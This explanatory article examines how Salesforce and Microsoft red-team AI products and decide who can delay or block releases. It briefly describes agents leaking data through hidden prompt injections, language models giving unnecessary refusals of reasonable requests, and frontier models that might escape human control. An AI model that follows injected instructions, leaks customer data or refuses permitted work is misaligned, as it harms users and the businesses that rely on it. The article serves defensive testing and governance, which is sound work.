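Someone who tests whether an AI system will accept violent or abusive images normally has to look at them, often hundreds in a row. Salesforce's testers used fuzzai so that nobody had to look at the images during the test. Their system gave language models images already known to be unsafe, and a judge checked each reply for a refusal.

Deciding whether an image is harmful is difficult and unpleasant. The method works because every image in the set is harmful, so the judge only has to recognise a refusal, which is much easier and can be done from the text alone.

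According to Salesforce, this saved staff many hours of labelling and helped the company comply with its safety policy for moderators and with legal requirements on exposure to toxic material. This benefit is probably underrated, since the job of ethics testing can involve reading and looking at disturbing material. When people do have to label harmful outputs, Salesforce says it may also draw up safeguards for their mental health.

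Salesforce hasn't published the refusal rates. Customers would need more than a high refusal rate to judge the model, because a model that refused every image would score 100%. The testers would also need to check that the model accepts harmless images, such as a photograph of a damaged car for an insurance claim. Someone must also have decided which images counted as unsafe.

### Microsoft's PyRIT and RAMPART

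Salesforce saw many parallels between fuzzai and Microsoft's PyRIT, which grew out of scripts that Microsoft's AI Red Team had been writing since 2022 (Microsoft, 2024). In one exercise, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts in a single category of harm and scored the replies within hours instead of weeks. PyRIT can also hold a longer conversation, using the score of each reply to generate the next message, whereas the pipeline Salesforce describes prepares its variants before sending them. The biggest difference is that anyone can download PyRIT and examine its scoring. Microsoft warns that PyRIT doesn't replace manual testing, because people are often needed to find risks nobody has thought of.

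PyRIT mainly helps security specialists test existing systems. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, which is built on PyRIT but is meant for engineers still developing an agent. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that engineers write safety tests alongside their ordinary software tests and run them whenever they change the product. If the red team finds that a hidden instruction makes the agent leak a contract, an engineer can turn that finding into a permanent test that will catch the fault if it returns. RAMPART checks what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what effects its actions had.

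RAMPART can run a test many times and pass the agent if it behaves safely in a set share of runs, which is at least 80% in Microsoft's example. At that threshold, an agent with a 10% chance of leaking a contract in each run would pass a 20-run test about 96% of the time. That might be tolerable for a minor failure, such as giving out a pancake recipe, but a test for leaked contracts should fail if even one run leaks a contract.

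### Agents need a sandbox

By late 2024, when Salesforce described fuzzai, its testers were already moving from chat assistants to agents. A judge that reads replies is enough for a system that only talks, but an agent can give a good reply and still cause harm through its other actions. It might copy Mr Dunn's contract into the notes on Ruth's customer record, then politely answer her question about her discount without mentioning him. Salesforce gives a similar reason for changing its methods: a privacy risk may appear only when an agent calls a function to fetch information from a database.

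The testers therefore need a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's surroundings where it can act without hurting anyone. For the sales agent, this would include a database of invented customers, a mailbox that sends nothing outside the sandbox, and the same permissions the agent would have in real use. If the product uses several agents that pass tasks to one another, the sandbox has to contain all of them, because one agent may treat another's harmless summary as an instruction.

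A sandbox makes some tests easier to judge. The testers can give the invented Mr Dunn a contract with an unusual number in it, then search for that number everywhere it shouldn't be. If it turns up in Ruth's record, the agent has leaked it, and the testers don't need a language model to judge the result. They would still need one to judge the remark about Ruth's budget, and a person to check its judgment, so the sandbox would help the ethics office less than it would help the security team.

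Salesforce was also working on a faster way to produce the first prompts. Its testers and AI Research wanted to give a red-teaming agent the basic documentation for a new feature, such as one that summarises phone calls, and have it propose ways to attack the feature. Fuzzai's mutators would then generate many variations of its suggestions. This could save much of the work of tailoring tests to each product. However, an agent that reads only the documentation may miss the same things as the people who wrote it, so the testers would still need to try their own ideas.

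Salesforce has published less about the joint tools since then, but there are signs that the teams still share them. In 2026 it advertised for an *Adversarial AI & Research Engineer* who would share purpose-built security tools with the engineering, research and ethics teams. Jason Ross, whom Salesforce thanked for contributing to fuzzai, also works on attack tools and data sets that those three groups use, according to a 2026 speaker biography from the security conference RVAsec. Neither source mentions fuzzai. On its current website, Salesforce describes its red teaming as manual and "semi-automated", which suggests that people still do a good deal of the work.

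Salesforce has also built a simulated workplace called CRMArena-Pro, according to an article in CRN India. The company's researchers use it to test agents on jobs such as sales forecasting, with synthetic data and safe connections to other software. The tests mainly measure how well agents do their jobs, but testers could use the same kind of environment to attack them. In its 2025 filing to the G7 scheme, Salesforce said it does all its testing inside the company, before launch and with non-confidential data. This protects real customers, but the invented records may be tidier than those agents handle in use.

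The permissions may differ too, because each business that buys the sales agent decides which records it can open and which messages it can send. An agent that never leaked a contract in Salesforce's sandbox might leak one after a customer gives it wider access. Smart Customer Service's *Salesforce Introduces Agentforce Testing Center* describes a product that lets customers test their own agents in a sandbox with AI-written questions, though a customer would still have to think of asking about Mr Dunn.

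## Employees and outside testers as a third source of findings

A flaw such as an agent leaking a contract can go unnoticed until someone thinks to test for it, and people who do the same job tend to think of the same tests. One tester told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, run into defences the developers have already built, and become less creative. Salesforce has therefore also invited other employees, and sometimes outside firms, to attack its products.

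A small team may also fail to recognise bias. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside the Seoul area. Many South Koreans look down on such graduates and think that is a fair judgement of their ability, so a tester from a prestigious university might accept a model's belittling remark about a regional degree as common sense. The participants used their own experiences of discrimination to work out how to get biased replies from language models.

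All 20 testers belonged to the group in question, so the study can't show how many of those replies testers outside it would have missed. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. A woman whose clients have mistaken her for an assistant would probably notice the sales agent's remark to Ruth right away.

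### The xGen hackathon

Salesforce's ethics office, AI Research lab and Offensive Security team ran the company's first AI red-teaming hackathon together. Over several weeks, more than 100 employees attacked a chat version of xGen, online or in Palo Alto, California. The organisers wanted people with varied experience, but they advertised on internal channels for AI, product testing and security, so the volunteers probably knew more about technology than the average employee.

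Salesforce suggested seven lines of attack:

| Area | What employees could try |
|---|---|
| Business use | Get the model to reveal sensitive customer data |
| General use | Get it to state falsehoods or misinformation |
| Brand protection | Get it to disparage Salesforce or another public company |
| Behaviour | Make it contradict itself |
| Languages | Get it to do something in another language that it wouldn't do in English |
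| Security | Try known prompt injection attacks |
| Code | Make it write inefficient code |

Bias isn't on the list, which is surprising because the ethics office helped to run the event. But the organisers meant the list as inspiration, and some employees went beyond it. The subjects of the prize-winning attacks included election integrity and breaches of the company's AI Acceptable Use Policy.

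Instructions can affect what testers find, at least when the testers are AI models. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one attacking model 45 versions of the instructions for a red-teaming exercise and had it make 22,500 attacks on five other models. The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Very general and very specific instructions both worked better than those in between. Human testers may respond differently, and those with experience of a problem probably depend less on instructions. Still, the study is a good reason for companies to publish their instructions with their results, as Salesforce did with its seven suggestions.

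Employees in earlier exercises had disliked copying prompts into a spreadsheet. For the hackathon, the organisers built a chat screen that needed no programming and recorded every prompt and reply automatically. Participants could write in any language, clear the conversation, or rewrite the model's system prompt. Rewriting the system prompt gave them more power than a customer of a finished product normally has, so some of their successes may be weak evidence about ordinary use.

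Participants could also remain anonymous, and Salesforce says most of the unconventional attacks came from people who did. People may hesitate to type a vile request if a manager can see who wrote it. But Salesforce doesn't say how many chose anonymity, and bolder testers may have been more likely to choose it.

The prizes for the most successful attacks went to an AI researcher and three people with security jobs. The prizes for the most interesting attacks went to another AI researcher, a manager from the ethical-use policy team and a member of the communications staff. Seven winners are too few to prove much, but the second group suggests that people outside the technical teams made useful contributions.

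### When testers count their own successes

During the hackathon, employees decided whether an attack had worked and could report a success at any point in a chat. Salesforce used their reports to run a live leaderboard and calculate an attack success rate. Self-reporting is quick, but the rate can be too high because people competing for a prize may claim doubtful successes, or too low because they won't report successes they don't recognise.

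In an invented example, an engineer tries prompt injection in 40 chats and reports 12 successes. Only eight were real, because in the other four the model wrote that it was dropping its rules but then followed them. A colleague from marketing tests for bias in 10 chats and reports one success. In three other chats, the model assumed that a senior customer must be a man, but the colleague didn't notice because the replies sounded normal.

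| | Chats | Reported successes | Real successes | Reported rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, prompt injection | 40 | 12 | 8 | 30% | 20% |
| Marketing colleague, bias | 10 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 40% |
| Together | 50 | 13 | 12 | 26% | 24% |

The overall rate is nearly right, but only because the two employees' mistakes almost cancel out. The separate rates are badly wrong, and a manager who relied on them would think that prompt injection was the main problem and that the model was rarely biased.

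Even if someone corrected the counts by checking all 50 chats against the same definition of success, the manager couldn't conclude that the model was twice as vulnerable to bias as to prompt injection, because the two employees had different skills and tried different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that many comparisons of attack success rates have this kind of fault.

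The rate also depends on whether each chat or each message counts as an attempt. If the engineer sent four messages in each chat, the 12 reported successes came from 160 messages, and counting by message lowers the rate from 30% to 7.5%. Salesforce doesn't say which it counted.

The company's reviewers went through thousands of prompts and replies, partly by hand and partly with software that included AI judges. They sorted these by type of harm, such as privacy, bias and toxicity, and calculated success and refusal rates for each type to see where the model needed the most work. They also looked for factors that made attacks succeed, such as length, language or a change to the system prompt. Finally, they examined circular refusals, in which the model declines and then answers anyway, and unnecessary refusals of reasonable requests.

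Salesforce then checked whether its toxicity and prompt injection detectors would have flagged the prompts. In a finished product, such detectors may block a prompt that would fool the model before it gets there, so the prompts they miss are a more urgent problem for developers.

The organisers' main lesson was to have the analysis software ready before the event. Otherwise, the developers may have moved on to a newer version of the model before anyone has sorted the results. Salesforce used the data in safety training for several xGen models and to improve its prompt injection detector, but its account of the hackathon doesn't give the success rates.

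### A bounty for biased code

Companies can also use bug bounties to look for bias. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who found bias in the software that cropped photographs on its site. The winning entry showed that the software favoured faces altered to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

In 2024, Salesforce held a bounty for employees to find problems in Agentforce for Developers, its coding assistant, as Cha, Lugo and Tan describe in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*. The employee whose report scored highest on a rubric covering bias, safety and privacy won a cash prize. A rubric can reward one serious discovery over ten trivial ones, whereas a prize for the most successes, like the one at the hackathon, encourages people to repeat whatever works.

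Some employees investigated whether the assistant would use a customer's gender as a factor when it wrote code to predict purchases. The winner was an engineer who works on product vulnerabilities. Salesforce doesn't say what the winning report was about, so it isn't clear whether the engineer found bias or a more familiar kind of privacy problem.

The reports didn't cover every risk, so the Responsible AI and Technology team in the ethics office ran more tests. Its staff wrote adversarial prompts by hand to test six broad qualities: truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics. They then worked with the product team and AI Research to choose narrower criteria that suited a coding assistant, such as leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups, and wrote more prompts for those.

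After the developers added guardrails, problematic outputs from adversarial prompts fell by 90%, but Cha and colleagues give neither the starting rate nor the number of prompts. A fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to 5 and a fall from 10 to 1 are both 90% reductions. They also don't say whether the final test used new prompts. If the team reused the prompts that had guided the repairs, the result probably overstates how well the assistant would handle new attacks.

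The bounty also gave employees a reason to report problems such as biased answers, which many public bounty programmes won't pay for. Salesforce has since encouraged employees to report responsible AI bugs they find while trying out products. This takes few resources, though employees have to recognise that a biased answer is a bug.

### Testing in character

Salesforce uses Employee Trust Testing to look for subtler bias. When it launched Agentforce for Service, which handles customers' questions and complaints, the company asked employees around the world to talk to the agent as characters they had invented. Salesforce's examples are a teacher from India who switches between English and Hindi, and a non-binary software engineer at a company in Japan. The company recruited testers through its employee networks, called Equality Groups, and included people with disabilities.

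The testers found that the agent responded inconsistently to different English dialects, to cultural references and to people who disclosed something about their identity. For example, it needed to handle a mention of a "partner" without making assumptions about a spouse. Salesforce says it also improved how the agent handles regional idioms and conversations that mix languages. These findings are useful, and an offensive security team would have had little reason to look for them. But Salesforce doesn't report how many people took part, how many problems they found or how much the agent improved.

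Salesforce also used the characters to avoid treating an Indian employee, for example, as a spokesperson for all Indians. Testers could give their characters particular jobs, problems and motives. The method still depends on how much the testers know. An employee in California who plays a teacher from Pune may only check how the agent treats a Californian's idea of an Indian teacher. Salesforce says the characters should reflect the testers' own experiences, which should help, but it then needs testers with relevant experiences for each market where it sells the product.

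Employees also differ from customers in ways that playing a character can't fully hide. They work for the company that makes the agent, and many know what it is supposed to do. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely used research on real users, and gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One company in their study did recruit particularly aggressive users to join its professional testers. Those users would help find attacks, but they wouldn't help the company learn much about how the product treats polite customers like Ruth.

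### Hiring outside testers

Outside testers aren't involved in the company's plans for a product and may approach it differently. Salesforce also had a political reason to use them. In September 2023, it and seven other companies signed voluntary AI commitments at the White House, including one to have internal and external red teams test their systems. Salesforce had outsiders test its coding assistant and PixelPlayground, an experimental model that handles multiple kinds of material, such as text and images. The testers tried to get biased or toxic code from the assistant and made unstructured attacks.

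Cha and colleagues draw five lessons for companies that hire such testers:

1. Choose a vendor with a successful record of adversarial testing in the same field.
2. Make sure its staff understand the product and its terminology, and can write software to produce useful prompts in large numbers.
3. Show them examples of good and bad prompts.
4. Check samples of their prompts and the product's replies while the work is under way.
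5. Limit the test to a particular group of products or a few types of risk.

These lessons are sensible ways to avoid paying for thousands of generic jailbreaks. A vendor who didn't know what a lead was could waste days testing the sales agent. But the third and fifth lessons also bring the outside testers closer to the company's own view of what can go wrong, which they are supposed to challenge. A company could follow all five lessons and still set aside a day or two for the vendor to try whatever it likes.

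Salesforce had completed 21 red-teaming exercises by September 2024, 19 of them internal and two external. It credits this work with a 35% reduction in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from a marketing feature, but again does not give the starting rate.

The number of exercises is a rough measure at best, because a hackathon with more than 100 participants and a few days' work by two specialists may each count as one. In May 2026 Salesforce updated its count of reviews but gave no new total for exercises. It still lists employee trust testing, hackathons and bounties among its methods.

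### What the work does to testers

Testers who look for harmful output have to read it, and they often have to prompt the system to produce it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this makes their work different from other jobs that involve disturbing material. A content moderator judges what somebody else has written, while a red teamer repeatedly plays a malicious person, imagines the harm that person might do and documents the result.

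Most companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One tester said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health." The strain was worst for people who worked with images and video, especially those who labelled violent or pornographic material.

Companies also gave much of the work to people who could not easily refuse it. One red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. At another company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to leave. One team made sure a counsellor helped users who became distressed while trying out its AI therapy product, but most of the professional testers in the study had no such help. The study covers only China, so conditions at Salesforce or Microsoft may be much better.

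Testing for bias can be particularly hard on the people best able to notice it. Participants in the South Korean study reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, though many also felt empowered by helping to protect others like them. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive material before they signed up. They also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma with a questionnaire, excluded seven who showed signs of it, and told them where to find counselling. An employer would find this screening hard to copy, because employees may not want their company to know their mental health results. It could at least warn volunteers clearly and let them stop without giving a reason.

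Salesforce offers its employees free sessions with licensed clinicians through Lyra Health, a mental health care company. Its confidential Warmline service lets women, LGBTQ+ employees and employees from several ethnic minorities talk to an advocate. Both depend on employees asking for help after the harm has begun. Limiting how long anyone spends on the worst material would probably prevent more harm, but a company that lets testers remain anonymous may not know who has read what. Salesforce offers this support to employees and doesn't say what help is available to an outside vendor's staff whose job is to try to make a product write abuse.

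## Who can delay or stop a release

A company can release an AI sales agent even after testers find that it insults customers. Whether it does depends largely on how much authority those testers have over the launch.

### Four powers a testing team can have

Suppose testers find the agent's remark about Ruth's budget a week before launch, but the product manager wants to go ahead. The testers may have one or more of four powers.

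| Power | What the testers can do | What happens if nobody settles the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Describe the problem and recommend a repair | The agent launches |
| Escalate | Take the dispute to someone more senior, who should decide | The agent launches |
| Withhold approval | Refuse to sign the launch form | The agent waits |
| Block | Forbid the launch, with no appeal to anyone who is responsible for selling the agent | The agent doesn't launch |

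The biggest difference is whether testers can withhold approval or only escalate their concerns, because this determines what happens by default. Testers who can only escalate have to persuade an executive to delay the product before the launch date, and an executive who is too busy to meet them has in effect chosen to launch. Under a release gate, the product can't launch until the testers approve it, so the product manager has to deal with any delay.

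Withholding approval can look the same from outside as blocking a release, but the two differ in who can overrule the testers. If the executive in charge of sales software can approve the agent in place of the ethics office, the office can delay the release but can't stop it. Even a block isn't final, since a chief executive can overrule almost any employee.

A company can also block products in advance by writing a rule. Salesforce did this when it decided not to develop facial recognition. Microsoft's 2025 filing to the G7 scheme describes "restricted uses" of AI, which the company's Office of Responsible AI defines and periodically updates. Such rules save testers from having the same argument about every product, but they cover only problems that someone has foreseen.

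### Salesforce files ethical problems as bugs

Salesforce records ethical problems in the system its engineers use to track software bugs. Each problem has an owner, a severity score and a deadline based on that score. If the product team doesn't resolve the problem, it can delay or block the launch, as any other critical bug can.

A bug stays open until someone closes it, even if the product manager changes jobs. It also appears on the list managers check when deciding whether a product is ready.

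The severity score matters most, because it sets the deadline and probably determines whether the launch has to wait. Anyone who can lower the score could release the product without openly overruling the ethics office. Salesforce hasn't published the scale or the deadlines, or said who settles disagreements about a score.

The choice of scale matters too. When outsiders report security flaws, Salesforce ranks them with a method based on one from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP's method combines the likelihood of an attack with its technical impact, such as lost confidentiality, and its business impact, such as financial loss, reputational damage and privacy violations. The leaked contract would score highly, but the remark about Ruth's budget would count for little except as a risk to the company's reputation. The method wasn't designed to measure harm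 to the person who reads an email.

The ethics office avoids this by scoring severity and frequency on its own scale. But if one system has both kinds of bug and engineers have time to fix only one before launch, someone has to decide how a serious insult compares with a moderate data leak.

Salesforce also told the G7 scheme that its higher-risk generative AI features need approval from the security, ethics and product legal teams, among others, so the ethics office and the security organisation can each withhold approval. The offensive security testers may not give approval themselves, but they work closely with those who do. The product security group responsible for their ExploitAI tests also reviews designs.

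The approval requirement applies only to features that Salesforce has classed as higher-risk, and that classification begins with the product team's own answers to a questionnaire. Salesforce also doesn't say who can overrule a refusal.

### Salesforce's councils and its board

Several groups of senior people can become involved in a dispute or hear about it afterwards.

| Group | Members | How often it meets |
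|---|---|---|
| AI Trust Council | Executives from security, product, engineering, AI research, product marketing, legal, user experience and the ethics office | Every two weeks |
| Ethical Use Advisory Council | Outside experts, executives and front-line employees | Quarterly |
| Human Rights Steering Committee | Executives from the ethics office, legal, privacy, procurement and other departments | Quarterly |
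| Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee | Members of the board of directors, who hear from the head of the ethics office | Quarterly |

The ethics office also takes some policies and products to the company's top executives for approval when it needs to.

The AI Trust Council is the only one of these groups that meets often enough to affect most launches. If a dispute arises at a random time, the average wait for a fortnightly meeting is one week and the longest is two. For a quarterly meeting, the average is about six and a half weeks and the longest is thirteen. Unless someone calls a special meeting, the board committee will usually hear about a disputed product after customers have started using it.

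Salesforce formed the AI Trust Council to "align and speed up decision-making for AI products". Speed is a reasonable aim, since a slow council encourages people to bypass it, but it doesn't ensure caution. Security and ethics are two of the eight functions on the council. Others, such as product and product marketing, have reasons to want a launch on time. Salesforce doesn't say whether the council votes or whether any member can delay a decision.

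The board committee could notice patterns that the faster groups can't. If executives had overruled the ethics office four times in a quarter, the directors could ask why. They would need someone to tell them, most obviously the head of the ethics office, who meets them every quarter.

### One finding, from discovery to decision

Salesforce hasn't published the full history of a disputed finding, so this example is invented. It follows the published process where one exists and uses the same made-up scoring scale as the earlier example about starter packages.

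Fifteen days before the launch of a new version of the sales agent, a tester in the ethics office writes to it as Ruth and asks about her discount. The reply contains both the leaked contract and the insult, so the tester files two bugs.

The security team rates the leak critical, and everyone agrees that customers should not see each other's contracts. Engineers change the database permissions. The testers then send the same email 300 times without getting the contract, and the security team closes the bug within four days.

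The remark takes longer. The tester sends 500 enquiries under different first names, and the agent makes an assumption about the customer's job in 10 of them, or 2%. That is a frequency of 3 on the invented scale. The tester also rates the severity 3, so the risk score is 3 × 3 = 9, above the office's limit of 6.

The product manager replies that nobody lost any money and that a salesperson could apologise, so the severity should be 2 rather than 3 on the five-point scale. That one-point difference would make the score 2 × 3 = 6 and let the launch proceed.

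The ethics office does not change its score, because a customer whom the agent has classed as unimportant may also get a worse offer. With nine days left, it takes the dispute to the AI Trust Council. The council attaches a condition instead of siding with either party. The agent must pass every question about discounts to a salesperson, and the engineers must stop it from guessing people's jobs.

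The testers try 300 new enquiries and find no failures. As in the earlier example, that puts the likely failure rate below about 1%, which is a frequency score of 2. The risk is now 3 × 2 = 6, and the office approves the launch. The head of the ethics office decides whether to mention it in the next quarterly update to the board committee.

The outcome would probably have been different if the tester had written as Ruth a day after the launch. The agent would already have been emailing customers, and any delay in settling the dispute would have favoured the product manager. To stop the agent, the ethics office would have needed the power to have it switched off, which is harder to use because customers would notice.

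Salesforce's review of its AI sales agent found that managers had difficulty overseeing the agent's emails. Salesforce didn't withdraw the agent over this, and the ethics office worked with the product team to add improvements to the plan for future versions. That may have been sensible, but planning later improvements is closer to giving advice than to blocking a release, and outsiders can't tell whether the ethics office agreed to the compromise or was overruled.

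### Microsoft's review before release

Microsoft's AI Red Team is independent of the product groups. According to the company's published accounts, however, the team finds risks and other people decide what to do about them, which puts it at "advise" on the scale above.

The decision comes in a central review before release. According to Microsoft, employees answer a small set of factual questions about a new generative AI product, and the system directs them to the requirements for the product's level of risk. Microsoft has added quality checks that should catch some wrong answers. When a product team red-teams its own lower-risk product, reviewers look at the results as part of the launch readiness assessment.

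Microsoft says the central review exists to verify that teams have dealt with the risks before release, which suggests that reviewers can block a launch. But it also says teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases last year to receive "guidance", so the reviewers may only give advice. The company doesn't report how many launches they delayed or refused, which would help show which description is more accurate.

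A release decision can involve more than approving or rejecting a product, as in the review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own health records. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks. The product might rely on poor sources, or it might answer without asking for details it needed. For example, someone who mentions a sore calf may not think to add that they just took a long flight, which makes a blood clot more likely.

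The team made the product favour credible medical sources and ask follow-up questions. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries then evaluated it. In May 2026 Microsoft released it only to selected US users aged 18 or over, because it had studied people like them beforehand.

A limited release is often a good compromise because a mistake can hurt fewer people. It can also become a way to avoid a decision. Unless the reviewers specify beforehand which results would stop the next stage, a limited release will tend to become a full one.

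Reviewers can also change how cautious a product is. In a late check of MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's image generator, reviewers found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce images of children the user hadn't asked for. The developers made the filter more sensitive to reduce this small risk of a very serious harm, although they knew it would block some harmless pictures and make the product worse for most users.

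If people can't agree, senior executives decide. In a statement to the British government, Microsoft (2023) said its system let it "convene leadership to make tough calls". The main forum is the Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

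These executives have the authority to stop any release, but they are also responsible for the company's success. A tester who thinks the executives have made a serious mistake has few options left. Microsoft recently extended its whistleblower policy to concerns about AI, which gives testers there another option, though most people would be reluctant to use it for a problem as minor as an insulting email.

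Microsoft makes its firmest promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers advanced models that could help someone build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, or that could escape human control. The company rates each capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or below. Microsoft says that if it can't reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

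Microsoft's promise to pause works like a block set in advance, although the company does the rating itself. A sales agent that leaks contracts would not trigger the pause. Microsoft checks its models for warning signs during and after training, before deployment, and at least every six months.

The published documents place the teams roughly as follows.

| Team | Strongest power the company describes |
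|---|---|
| Salesforce's ethics office | Withhold approval of higher-risk generative AI features |
| Salesforce's security organisation | Withhold approval of the same features |
| Microsoft's AI Red Team | Advise |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Somewhere between escalating and withholding approval |
| Senior executives at both companies | Block |

Salesforce's reviewers formally have more direct power than Microsoft's red team, but they may not stop more launches, because a respected adviser can have more effect than a reviewer who always approves the release eventually.

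### The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft had a further review for some of the most advanced models. Many of its products run on OpenAI's models, and in 2021 the two companies set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine such models before release. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review. The board then considered detailed records from the companies' teams of how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

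Microsoft then did a separate safety review of each model inside the product it planned to sell. This order made sense because the joint board could assess what the model was capable of before Microsoft examined what it might do with access to someone's email.

A joint board has one advantage over an internal one: half its members don't work for the company that built the model. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and sold its models, so both companies stood to gain from a release. The board also had power only over models submitted to it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* and Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* relay allegations that some releases went ahead without its review.

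It isn't clear whether the board still exists, because Microsoft's 2026 account of how it reviews releases doesn't mention the board. The companies still have reason to cooperate. Under the agreement Microsoft (2026) announced in April, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud service.

OpenAI and Microsoft now each describe their own arrangements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it has paused some training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.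 Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some of the same topics. Neither company presents its arrangements as a successor to the joint board, and neither company's arrangements give it a formal say over the other's models.

### Builders, checkers and auditors

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The people who run a business activity are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance set rules for them and check their work. Internal auditors examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, popularised the model in 2013 and shortened its name to the Three Lines Model in 2020.

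In this model, product teams are the builders. Ethical-use offices and offensive security teams are mostly checkers, although people sometimes call them auditors. A checker might test the sales agent by writing to it under the name Ruth, while an auditor might take 40 closed ethics bugs and find out how many had their severity lowered in the week before a launch, who lowered it and why.

Salesforce's security work has something like all three lines. Salesforce told the G7 scheme that outside auditors examine its security controls at least once a year for various certifications, but it mentioned no similar audit of its ethics reviews. Outsiders therefore regularly check whether the security team follows its own procedures, while the ethics office may have only its own account to show that it does the same.

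One argument for independent checkers is that a product team usually gains from launching on time, through sales, bonuses or the relief of finishing. However, the same team will also suffer if the product fails badly in public.

People who want a launch will tend to judge the remaining risks leniently. The product manager who rated the remark about Ruth's budget a 2 may have believed the rating was right. This doesn't require dishonesty, because there are usually reasonable arguments for a lower score, and the manager has a motive to find them.

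Testers' pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the managers whose products they test. A tester who reports to the product manager can still file a bug, but may describe it more gently or decide that it isn't worth an argument. This probably happens more with ethical problems than with security flaws, because a tester can prove that a system leaked a contract but has to argue that its remark was insulting.

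A separate chain of command protects testers from a product manager's deadline but not from the company's strategy. The ethics office, the security team and the product team all work for the same chief executive, who wants the company to grow. In 2018, the employees who objected to Salesforce's border contracts were disagreeing with the chief executive, Marc Benioff, who answered only to the board.

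At Salesforce, the ethics office's product managers help design safeguards and then help judge whether those safeguards are good enough, so they are partly reviewing their own work. Salesforce can have a separate testing group check a safeguard, but that group belongs to the same office. Microsoft separates design from review more clearly because its red team leaves repairs to the product teams.

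Critics can argue that independent testers know too little about the product. They may see it late, try attacks no real customer would use, and miss faults that are obvious to someone who knows the business. For example, Salesforce's student recruitment agent failed to match courses with slightly different names. Someone who had worked in college admissions would probably have tested that early.

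Distant testers may also lack influence. An engineer can ignore an email from another department more easily than a colleague at the next desk. A tester who works with the engineers every day may get a fault fixed just by mentioning it, without a bug report or a meeting. Many faults are probably fixed this way and never recorded in a company's statistics. Product teams may stop volunteering information if they come to see the testers as police.

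It is best to separate looking for problems from deciding about them. People who know the product should help to test it, but they shouldn't set the final severity score or close the ethics office's bugs. Salesforce does some of this through its kickoff meetings, and Microsoft does some through its responsible AI champions. At Microsoft, experts who are independent of a model's developers also decide when to bring in outside specialists to evaluate the model's most dangerous capabilities.

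This deals well with a distant team's lack of knowledge but only partly with its lack of influence. A distant team has influence if a product can't launch without its approval, but if it can only advise, it depends on others to act. Microsoft's red team officially has only an advisory role, so the usefulness of its independence depends on the central reviewers and executives who read its findings.

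### What outside rules require

Most outside rules on internal testing are voluntary or limited to companies that build the most powerful models, known as frontier developers. Salesforce mainly builds products around models, including other companies', so the strictest rules don't apply to it.

The first widely publicised promises were the White House commitments on red teaming, which Microsoft and six other companies made in July 2023. Salesforce signed them two months later, and Apple followed in 2024. In its own list of commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to use independent red team testers for high-risk systems and to share summaries of tests on its most capable models. By October 2023, it was arranging for its AI Red Team to test every generative AI product it classed as high-risk.

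In May 2024 Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made further promises about dangerous capabilities, which led to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Salesforce signed a different document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. None of these promises carried a penalty for breaking them. Their main effect was probably that employees could cite them when asking for more testers.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary but more specific. It groups the work into four functions:

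- Govern, which includes assigning responsibilities and making senior executives answerable for decisions about risk.
- Map, which means identifying the risks of a system in its setting.
- Measure, which includes regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who didn't build the system.
- Manage, which includes deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead, and being able to switch a system off.

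This supports much of what an ethics office would want, but it doesn't say testers should be able to stop a launch. Microsoft organises its programme around the four functions. Salesforce says its developers comply with the framework, though a company can say this without anyone checking.

ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, adds a check by setting requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigned responsibilities, assessments of how systems affect people, impartial internal audits and regular reviews by top management. Any company, including Salesforce, can apply to an outside body for certification that it meets these requirements, and large customers may ask for a certificate before they buy. The certificate covers the management system, so it doesn't mean that anyone has tested whether a particular agent leaks contracts, and the company still decides who can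 block a release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says much more about who should do what. Its chapter on safety and security asks companies to assign responsibility for four jobs:

1. Overseeing how the company handles serious risks.
2. Managing those risks in practice.
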